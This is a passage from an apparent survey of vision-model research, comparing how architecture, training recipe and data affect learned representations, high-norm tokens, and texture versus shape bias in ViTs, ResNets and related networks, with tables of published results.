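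Raghu and colleagues calculated CKA with an unbiased estimator, which should keep chance scores close to zero even in wide networks. But they didn't compare two ViTs or two ResNets trained from different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the dissimilarity between the ViTs and ResNets comes from the architecture.

A ViT's layers resemble one another largely because of its residual connections. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without these connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it. Residual connections carry a larger share of each vector in ViTs than in ResNets.

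If a vector passes almost unchanged through ten layers, CKA will be high even if the small additions along the way contain important new features. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses SAEs to follow individual features.

To see how locally a ViT works, Raghu and colleagues measured how far each attention head reaches. For an image with $n$ patches at positions $p_i$, the mean distance is

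$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, \|p_i - p_j\|$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$. They averaged this over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally.

How far an attention head looks across the image also affects what it computes. Raghu and colleagues grouped heads in the first block from most local to most global and compared each group's output with the early layers of a ResNet. The more global groups were less similar to the ResNet. This links at least part of the difference between the architectures to the transformer's early access to distant parts of the image.

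Whether a vision transformer forms local attention heads in its lowest layers depends on both the amount of training data and the size of the model. When the two largest ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, their lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn to attend locally on ImageNet alone, so vision transformers do not always need huge datasets to learn locality. A convolutional network works locally in its early layers however much data it has.

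The way the two families classify images largely explains an apparent difference in how well they preserve location. In the last layer of a ViT, most patch vectors were still most similar to the part of the image they started from, while in a ResNet this link was much weaker. A ResNet averages the vectors at all positions before it classifies the image, whereas a standard ViT uses a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT that averaged its patches instead, its patch vectors were much less tied to their locations.

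### Background patches that describe the whole image

In many ViTs, the output vectors of a few patches no longer describe those patches' own part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied these patches in DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained without labels (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023). In the largest model, about 2% of the patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, known as high-norm tokens. They appeared mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

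Linear probes showed that these vectors hold less information about their position than normal patches do, and more about the image's class. A probe identified the position of a normal patch 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% for a high-norm patch. On a dataset of aircraft, a probe given one normal patch classified the image correctly 17.1% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a high-norm patch. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where the accuracies were 65.8% and 69.0%.

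Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. To give it another place to do this, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared. Classification accuracy changed little, but with DINOv2, the score of a method that finds objects from the patch vectors rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset. With OpenCLIP, which learns from images and their captions, the same score fell slightly. Some recent designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), include four registers by default.

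The information in high-norm tokens doesn't have to be in any particular place. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an OpenCLIP model seem to drive the high norms. By changing where such neurons were active, they could move the high-norm tokens to any patch, or into a blank extra token that was absent during training. Moving them to the blank token left accuracy intact, but setting the neurons to zero lowered it by about 20%, so the model depends on what these tokens provide.

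Registers don't remove every difference from convolutional networks. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how closely each patch vector $x_p$ resembles the vector $g$ that represents the whole image:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot g}{\|x_p\|\,\|g\|}$$

They then calculated how often the patch with the highest score lay inside a box around the main object:

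| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO (no labels) | 71.1% | 45.3% | not reported |
| OpenCLIP (captions) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

The ViTs scored lower under all three kinds of training, and registers didn't help. Shi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with identical hyperparameters. The ViT scored between about 42% and 44% throughout training, always below the ResNet.

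They tested whether attention causes this background bias by limiting attention to small windows in a smaller ViT. When every layer used these windows, the share of top-scoring patches on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The rise suggests that long-range attention contributes to the bias, though the restricted model was also a worse classifier.

The comparison with ResNets is harder to interpret because $g$ is the average of the vectors at all positions in a ResNet but the class token in a standard ViT. Averaging alone changed the patch vectors in the experiment by Raghu and colleagues, so part of the gap may come from how $g$ is defined rather than from convolution.

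### Architecture, scale or training?

Researchers have found high-norm tokens in small vision transformers as well as large ones, although the first results suggested that they emerge as models get larger. Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest of six sizes of DINOv2, and only after a third of training. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that they emerged when its developers scaled up to seven billion parameters. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), however, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues found at least as many in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

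Training also affects whether a vision transformer develops high-norm tokens. At the medium "base" size, OpenCLIP and the label-trained DeiT-III have them, but DINOv2 does not. The three models have much the same architecture, so the difference presumably comes from the data, the objective or the training recipe. The models differ in all of these, so the comparison can't show which is responsible.

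These tokens can also appear in models without attention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mamba®*, found them in Vision Mamba, which replaces attention with a state-space model that scans the patches in both directions. They appeared even in the smallest version and covered more of the background than in ViTs. Even so, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) credits gates and modified attention weights with preventing such outliers. In DINOv3, however, changes to the attention mechanism left some high-norm patches in place.

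ViTs and Vision Mamba can move information across the whole image within one layer, which a ResNet cannot do in its early layers. Shi and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in any of their three ResNets. Long-range mixing may therefore make such tokens possible, and training may determine whether they form.

Swin, a transformer that limits attention to windows, doesn't fully fit this explanation. Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-norm patches there too, though these formed coherent clusters instead of isolated spots. A probe could also reconstruct the pixels slightly better from Swin's high-norm patches than from its normal ones, the reverse of the result for DINOv2.

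A probe correctly identified the position of every high-norm patch in PVT, a transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages. That may only mean that such patches always appear in the same place. Baxevanakis and colleagues also defined high-norm patches as the top 2% in each model, so every model has some, even if they don't form a distinct group. They conclude that the information these patches hold depends on the architecture, but that the patches' origin is still unknown.

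### A controlled test on biological images

Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, compared architectures under more closely matched conditions. They trained four types of network from scratch on the same images: a convolutional network, a ViT, a multilayer perceptron and a Fourier neural operator. The Fourier neural operator describes an image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves:

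$$y = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R \cdot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $R$ contains the learned weights. Each wave spans the whole image, so every output depends on every pixel. The network works mainly with long waves, which biases it towards large, smooth structures.

Evarts and colleagues used two datasets. One had 9,252 microscope images of gastruloids, which are clusters of human stem cells that mimic early embryos. They photographed 1,058 gastruloids, half with normal and half with abnormal numbers of chromosomes, every six hours for two days. The other dataset had 15,000 images from 1,000 simulated tumours, half of which grew among healthy cells.

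Each network compressed an image into 16 numbers. One decoder rebuilt the image from these numbers and another predicted when it was taken, with a combined loss of

$$L = 0.9\, L_{\text{image}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{time}}$$

All models had between 2.74 and 2.79 million parameters. Evarts and colleagues trained each architecture four times, with new starting weights and a new split of the data each time.

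All four architectures rebuilt the images about equally well. Evarts and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the compressed images to tell normal gastruloids from abnormal ones, and tumours grown alone from tumours grown among healthy cells. The table gives the average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Architecture | Gastruloids | Simulated tumours |
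|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.09 |
| Convolutional network | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.67 ± 0.15 | 0.63 ± 0.10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

The convolutional network and the Fourier neural operator did best, and the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. They also gave the best predictions of most measurements, such as a gastruloid's area.

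Evarts and colleagues compared the scale of the features by mapping which parts of an image most influenced its reconstruction. The maps showed many small, scattered spots for the convolutional network and broad, connected areas for the Fourier neural operator. They also changed the most useful components of the compressed image one at a time and decoded the result. The changes produced mostly fine, mixed patterns in the convolutional network, though with some larger structures. They tended to form rings or rays around the centre in the Fourier neural operator.

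These differences match the two inductive biases, but Evarts and colleagues judged them by eye and didn't measure spatial scale. Part of the contrast could also come from the influence maps, which use each network's last spatial layer. A layer built from long waves tends to produce smooth maps whatever it has learned. Measuring the size of the patterns in the decoded images would be a better test, since all four networks had the same type of decoder.

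The study provides less evidence about vision transformers because its ViT did no better than guessing at classification and produced influence maps with no consistent pattern. The model had only one transformer block and trained on a small dataset without pretraining, which Evarts and colleagues suggest as reasons for its poor results. An earlier survey, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), reports that standard ViTs capture fine detail less effectively, but this experiment can't confirm that.

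### Do the networks represent different concepts?

Two networks can represent the same concept at different depths, in different patches or at different scales. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared concepts without requiring the layers to correspond. It compared three ResNets, two ViTs and three image generators. A generator produced 1,600 images, and the other models processed them. The study resized each unit's activation map to a common grid, correlated the maps over all images and positions, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches.

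The models compared typically had around 50 concepts in common. For pictures of people holding a tench, these included the head, the hand, the shirt and the fish, as well as contours and shading. Neither convolution nor attention is therefore necessary for learning these concepts. However, the training sets differed. Most of the models trained on ImageNet, but one ResNet trained on captioned web images and one generator on cats or horses. The method also keeps only successful matches, so it can show that some concepts are shared but not that the rest differ.

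The shared units are a small and shrinking part of larger models, according to Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared vision transformers with up to five billion parameters and found that the number of matched neurons grows roughly as

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $N$ is the total number of neurons. With $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as many neurons give only about four times as many matches. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the growth. Since all these models were transformers, the shrinking share of matches can't be due to a contrast with convolution, and unmatched neurons needn't mean different concepts.

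Brain recordings provide some indirect evidence. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared SAE features with brain activity in people viewing the same photographs. For each small region of the visual cortex, they found the most similar feature in each model. The average similarity was 0.233 for a ViT and 0.231 for a ResNet, both trained on images and captions with OpenAI's CLIP method. For four ViTs trained in other ways, the average ranged from 0.198 to 0.225.

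On this measure, changing the training made more difference than changing the architecture. But the two CLIP models could match the brain equally well even if they had learned different features. A more direct test would train a ResNet and a ViT on the same images and match their sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, as in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba. For a baseline, it would also match features between models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds.

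## Does texture reliance come from convolution or from training?

Researchers have weakened or even reversed convolutional networks' preference for texture by changing the training while keeping the architecture. A network with this preference might recognise a cat by its fur instead of its outline. Many other researchers had come to see the preference as inherent to these networks, whose local windows could plausibly cause it.

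### The cue-conflict test

The idea spread after Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these cue-conflict images by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's activations match one picture in content and another in style. The style measure is

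$$G_{ab} = \sum_p x_{p,a}\, x_{p,b}$$

where $x_{p,a}$ is entry $a$ of the activation vector at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, it captures which local patterns occur together but not where they are.

From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in 16 categories. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network names the shape of $n_s$ images and the texture of $n_t$, its shape bias is

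$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three older networks. All four networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so these results alone don't show whether texture reliance comes from convolution or from training.

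To separate the effects of convolution and training, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. Its training started from the weights of a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the preference for texture was reversible. In the paper that made texture bias famous, they argued against convolution as the cause, concluding that the bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

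### Crops, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked to ordinary training for the causes of texture bias. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters built from copies of a small letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so convolution doesn't prevent a network from learning shape.

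Random cropping during training is one cause of texture reliance. The standard recipe cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes only 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The piece may show a cat's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then returned to random crops and added other changes one after another:

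| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less than data augmentation. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.9% when it learned from labels and 37.0% with SimCLR, an objective that rewards similar representations for altered copies of the same photograph. But when Hermann and colleagues added SimCLR's augmentation to training with labels, shape bias reached 40.4%, so the augmentation probably explains most of the difference.

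One experiment tested the role of convolution by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that uses attention in place of every convolution. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, which is good evidence that the convolution operation doesn't cause the texture bias. However, each attention layer covered only a seven-by-seven neighbourhood, so the experiment couldn't test whether access to the whole image makes a difference.

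Other architectural differences had larger effects. AlexNet's shape bias was 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50's under all three objectives that Hermann and colleagues used to train both. Both networks are convolutional, so the presence or absence of convolution can't explain the gap.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the training more radically. They started with blurred, low-contrast and faintly coloured images, roughly as a newborn would see them, and gradually improved them to adult quality. On 1.5 million photographs, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to as much as 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training.

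Lu and colleagues kept the photographs and labels the same throughout. Shape bias also rose in all eight other architectures they tried, including vision transformers. Shape bias was lower when they shuffled the stages of development, so the order in which a network sees the altered images matters too.

### Two architectures and two kinds of training

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that matches them in accuracy. Some of the models had learned from labels and others from captions, using the CLIP method. Their shape biases form a two-by-two table at each model size:

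| Size and training | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Base, labels | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| Base, CLIP | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Largest, labels | 41.3% | 57.1% |
| Largest, CLIP | 67.0% | 58.5% |

At the base size, switching from ConvNeXt to ViT raises shape bias by 6.5 points when the models are trained with labels, but only 0.5 points when they are trained with CLIP. Switching from labels to CLIP raises it by 12.6 points for ConvNeXt and 6.6 for ViT. Among the largest models, even the direction of the architecture's effect depends on the training, since the ViT has the higher shape bias with labels and ConvNeXt does with CLIP.

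The rows differ in training data as well as objective. The label-trained models learned from ImageNet and a larger version of it, the base CLIP models from 400 million captioned web images, and the largest CLIP models from about two billion. The table therefore can't separate the effect of captions from that of the dataset, or the effect of a CLIP model's size from that of the amount of data it learned from. Vishniakov and colleagues used one existing model per cell, so there is also no baseline for variation between random seeds.

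### Removing one cue at a time

These results all rely on cue-conflict images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises their use on three grounds. The borrowed texture also carries colour and fragments of shape. It covers the background as well as the object, which strengthens its signal. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

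A forced choice also measures which cue a network follows when the two conflict, not how much it needs either cue in an ordinary photograph. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't show how well a network recognises the cues. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

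Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid mainly breaks up the overall outline (global shape), while a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts (local shape). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey.

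They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose a category from a list of words instead of icons. They could also answer that the picture was not clear. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
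| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93% | 42% | 90% | 96% |
| ConvMixer | 92% | 44% | 82% | 89% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| ViT trained with CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

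Trained with the basic recipe, ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was removed than when texture was. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and that the older ones depend mainly on local shape. This conclusion is compatible with the cue-conflict results if the networks were responding partly to fragments of shape in the borrowed textures.

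But the 80% and the 28% aren't directly comparable. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of an image's texture, but the finer shuffle left only about 18% of its shape. Texture may therefore matter more than it appears to from the table.

Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. To isolate their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew only the edges from an eight-by-eight shuffle over intact photographs. This lowered ResNet-50's score to 54% with the basic recipe and 55% with the modern one, while full shuffling lowered it to 7% and 34%. The edges therefore account for some of the drop, but they don't explain why the modern recipe helps on shuffled images.

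The modern recipe trains networks for six times as long and uses much stronger augmentation. One technique, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and a second erases random patches. The rise from 28% to 62% may therefore partly reflect training on disrupted images rather than a better representation of shape, a possibility Burgert and colleagues also mention.

Kim and colleagues measured shape and texture separately, with 6,000 images that each contain only one of the two. A network's sensitivity to shape is

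$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of shape images and $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels for image $i$. A correct first guess counts 1 and a correct second guess counts 0.5. They calculate sensitivity to texture in the same way.

A standard ResNet-50 looks strongly biased towards texture on cue-conflict images, with a texture preference of 77%, but balanced on another test, where texture made up 49% of its combined sensitivity. Kim and colleagues chose categories that are easy to recognise by shape or by texture, so a different selection could shift the 49%.

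The apparent effect of training also depends on the test. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images slightly altered to fool it, greatly increased the preference for shape on cue-conflict images, but Kim and colleagues found no significant change on the separate images.

### How much is left for architecture?

Several convolutional networks still performed poorly without local shape despite modern training recipes. Burgert and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture or limited capacity may still play a role. But the poor performers, MobileNetV3 and the two EfficientNets, were trained without CutMix, while ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt were trained with it, so training may explain some of the difference.

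ConvMixer is a better example because it did train with CutMix and still kept only 44%, but it trained for 150 passes through the data, compared with 600 for the modern ResNet-50 and 300 for ConvNeXt.

MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 are the most closely matched pair. As far as Burgert and colleagues could reconstruct the recipes, the two networks trained with identical settings, yet MobileNetV3 kept 22% of its accuracy and EfficientNetV2 kept 42%. This 20-point gap is hard to attribute to the recipe. It could reflect differences in the networks' layers or sizes (5.4 million and 24 million parameters) or, less plausibly, chance.

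Kim and colleagues also found differences between architectures trained with the same strategy. Swin, which uses windowed attention, and CMT, which combines convolution with attention, were more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT. If local processing favoured texture, one would expect the opposite. Kim and colleagues suggest that combining local detail step by step into a view of the whole image helps a network recognise shape.

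### Photographs, medical images and views from above

Burgert and colleagues also applied their method to ResNet-50s trained on different kinds of images, with five datasets of each kind. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape. Those trained on medical images relied more on colour than the others did, and those trained on remote sensing (aerial and satellite) images relied more on texture.

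This makes sense given the tasks, since colour helps identify stained cells or skin conditions, and fields and residential areas look like textures from above. The architecture and the basic augmentation were the same in all three groups, so neither can explain the contrast. But the labels changed along with the images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

Pretraining on ImageNet also affected which features the networks relied on. In the main results, the networks for everyday photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote-sensing networks had trained from scratch. When the networks for everyday photographs also trained from scratch, they depended more on texture and colour. Pretraining the remote-sensing networks on ImageNet made them less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour.

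### What a network represents and what it relies on

Cue-conflict and removal tests measure which features a network's decisions depend on, but the network may also represent features it doesn't use. Hermann and colleagues checked this by training linear probes on the activations of texture-biased networks for cue-conflict images. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

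The networks therefore represented shape even though they usually answered with the texture. Shape became harder to decode in AlexNet's final layers and after ResNet-50 averaged its activations over all positions. A higher shape bias after retraining doesn't by itself show whether the network has learned new features or its last layers only give more weight to features it already had.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which features networks use. They generated pairs of images, each pair built from one set of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Because the pieces are identical, a network has to use their arrangement to tell the two images apart. It scores a point only if it classifies both correctly, so guessing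 among nine categories would score about 1%.

A test of 86 models included two medium-sized ViTs with 16-pixel patches and similar ImageNet accuracy. The one trained on labels scored 23.6%, not far above a ResNet-50's 16.7%, while the one trained on images and text scored 77.8%. Training can therefore make a large difference within one architecture, although here too the data and the objective changed together.

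Training on stylised images greatly raises shape bias but hardly improved the anagram score. It seems to make networks depend less on texture without teaching them much about how parts fit together. Lu and colleagues found something similar with abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images grouped the pictures mainly by scene, while one trained on images that gradually improved during training grouped them by shape. In this case, changing the training altered the network's representation as well as its decisions.

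Doshi and colleagues also compared activations. In every layer of ResNet-50, two images made of the same pieces produced more similar activations than two images of the same kind of object made of different pieces. In the later layers of a large ViT trained on images and text, the two images of the same kind of object produced more similar activations. The two models differ in architecture, data and objective, so the comparison does not show why their representations differ.

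### When a trait belongs to the architecture

ResNet-50's shape bias ranged from about 20% to 90%, depending on its training. No two architectures with similar training differed by nearly as much in these experiments. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Lu and colleagues searched for training settings that produce a high shape bias, and nobody searched architectures in a similar way. But the range is wide enough to show that a low score under one training recipe isn't a property of convolution.

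The effects of architecture and training are easiest to confuse when the compared networks come from different periods. Vishniakov and colleagues point out that ViTs are usually trained with more advanced recipes than the ResNets they are compared with. Better augmentation or longer training may then produce a difference that looks like an effect of attention. To attribute a trait to an architecture, researchers need to vary the recipe and the data and check that the trait persists.

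BagNets are modified ResNet-50s whose units each see only a small patch of the image, nine by nine pixels in the most restricted version. After training on ordinary ImageNet, this version's top five predictions included the correct label 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an unmodified ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested both networks on stylised images, the figures fell to 10.0% for the BagNet and 79.0% for the ResNet-50.

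BagNets also scored between 1.4% and 5.5% on the anagrams. Unlike ResNet-50, they have no layer that can relate distant parts of an object, so changing the training images can't remove this limitation.

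## What changes when only the training data varies?

Most of the texture experiments kept the same photographs and changed how networks trained on them. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to hold the architecture and training recipe fixed and change only the examples. They can do this in several ways, and the results depend on which they choose.

### New samples, new distributions and new labels

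Researchers can vary the training data by drawing a new sample from the same source, such as by training two networks on different halves of a photograph collection. The pictures differ, but subjects such as cats are about as common in both halves. Researchers can also switch to a different distribution, such as satellite images instead of holiday photographs. Or they can keep the pictures and change only the labels, so that one network learns to name the shape in each picture and another learns to name the colour.

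Using new samples or a new distribution changes the data, but relabeling the same inputs changes the objective, because the network is then trained to produce different outputs.

The distinction between data and objective is slightly less clear for language models, because the text supplies both the input and the correct answer. Switching from novels to computer code changes what the model has to predict, but the objective is still next-token prediction, so this counts as a change of data. A new collection of labelled images usually has new labels, so data and objective change together, as they did for the ResNet-50s trained on everyday, medical and aerial images.

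### How much do shared examples matter?

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of networks and varied the share of training examples the two had in common, from none to all, while keeping the task, architecture and training set size the same. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) and small GPT-style transformers. They trained ten pairs per image dataset and six per text dataset.

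They compared the members of each pair by CKA, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The table gives the ends of those lines, from no shared examples to all shared:

| Model and training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.45 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.74 (handwritten digits), 0.57 → 0.67 (house numbers) |
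| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.77 (handwritten digits), 0.70 → 0.77 (house numbers) |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.98 (handwritten digits), 1.00 → 1.00 (house numbers) |
| GPT-style, Shakespeare | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.84 (simple stories), 0.78 → 0.85 (Wikipedia) |

On CIFAR-100, two ResNets trained with no photographs in common scored 0.45, while two trained on the same photographs scored 0.57. Both scores are well below 1, and most of the shortfall is not due to which photographs the networks saw.

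The line explained 98% of the variation in the ResNets' scores on familiar images, but only 6% to 39% on digits and house numbers. The ResNets' scores were higher on these unfamiliar images, perhaps because pictures of digits differ from one another in fewer ways than photographs do. The autoencoders provide almost no evidence either way, because a pair that starts at 0.99 has little room to become more similar. Li, Vu and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders were too small to learn rich representations.

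They also trained GPT-style models on mixtures of up to three text collections and varied how many collections each pair of models shared. They call this a change of task because the collections differ in style. But all the models predict the next token, so in the terms used above it is a change of distribution.

On text from collections that neither model had trained on, the fitted score rose from 0.58 when the models shared no training collections to 1.00 when they shared all of them. This increase is much larger than the 0.07 change between different samples of Shakespeare, which suggests that the distribution matters more than the particular examples.

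The size of the effect is uncertain. The line explained only 48% of the variation, and 1.00 is higher than one would expect from two separately trained networks. A later version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, makes a weaker claim about text, reporting clear evidence for classifiers but weaker trends for models that generate language. It also reports that images altered to fool one vision model are more likely to fool another with similar representations, so the similarity probably involves features that the networks use.

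### The same images with different labels

To isolate the objective, Li, Vu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on their synthetic pictures, which combine eight shapes, ten digits and ten colours. The table again gives values from the fitted lines:

| What the two networks learned to name | Synthetic images | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape; digit | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
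| Two attributes each, one in common | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Shape, digit and colour; the same | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Two networks trained on identical images can therefore have almost nothing in common by this measure. The attributes in these images are independent, so a network trained to classify the shape gains nothing from representing the digit. Labels for real photographs are rarely so unrelated. For example, a network trained to distinguish dogs from cats and one trained to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes could both use features that detect grass.

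The experiment also changed the difficulty of the task. The networks in the first row distinguished 8 or 10 classes and those in the last row distinguished 800, so some of the rise could come from the richer labels rather than from the agreement between them. Comparing two networks that were both trained to classify only shape would have shown how much of the rise came from the richer labels.

The number of classes may also explain an odd result from another of their experiments, which varied how many classes each pair of classifiers shared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score fell from 0.76 with no shared classes to 0.65 with all classes shared. Li, Vu and colleagues point out that the activations were more spread out when the networks had more classes to learn. But uniform rescaling doesn't affect CKA, so a wider spread can't lower it unless the shape of the representation also changes.

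The experiments' summary statistic is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the degree of overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared labels and 0.75 when both varied together. These figures don't measure the size of the effects, because a tiny but perfectly regular rise in CKA would also give high mutual information. The figure for data is an average over several kinds of model, including the autoencoders that hardly varied, while the figure for labels comes from one network and one synthetic dataset.

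### Task against architecture

Hermann and Lampinen had already compared the effect of the task with that of architecture in 2020. They generated 100,000 pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, in all combinations, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three attributes. Then they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each network, it computes how differently the network represents every pair of images $i$ and $j$,

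$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector for image $i$. The similarity of two networks is the correlation between their two lists of $D_{ij}$.

Two networks trained to name the shape had a similarity of 0.624. Networks trained on different tasks were much less alike, and each resembled an untrained network more than it resembled the other. Comparing an AlexNet with a ResNet-50, instead of two networks of the same design, changed the similarity much less than changing the task did. On a second set of pictures, which showed large letters made of small letters, architecture mattered slightly more.

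This is direct evidence that the task can matter more than the architecture, but it covers only a narrow range of architectures, since both networks are convolutional. A vision transformer might have differed more.

Two networks trained to name textures scored only 0.408, less than the 0.619 between two untrained networks. The seed baseline therefore depends on the task. If someone compared an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 that both name textures, but took the baseline from networks that name shapes, a gap of about 0.2 would wrongly look like an effect of architecture.

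Hermann and Lampinen suggest a reason why harder features give less consistent results: there may be more ways to compute them. Take the exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it in at least two ways:

| Input | Units for "both" and "at least one" | Units for "only the first" and "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
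| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

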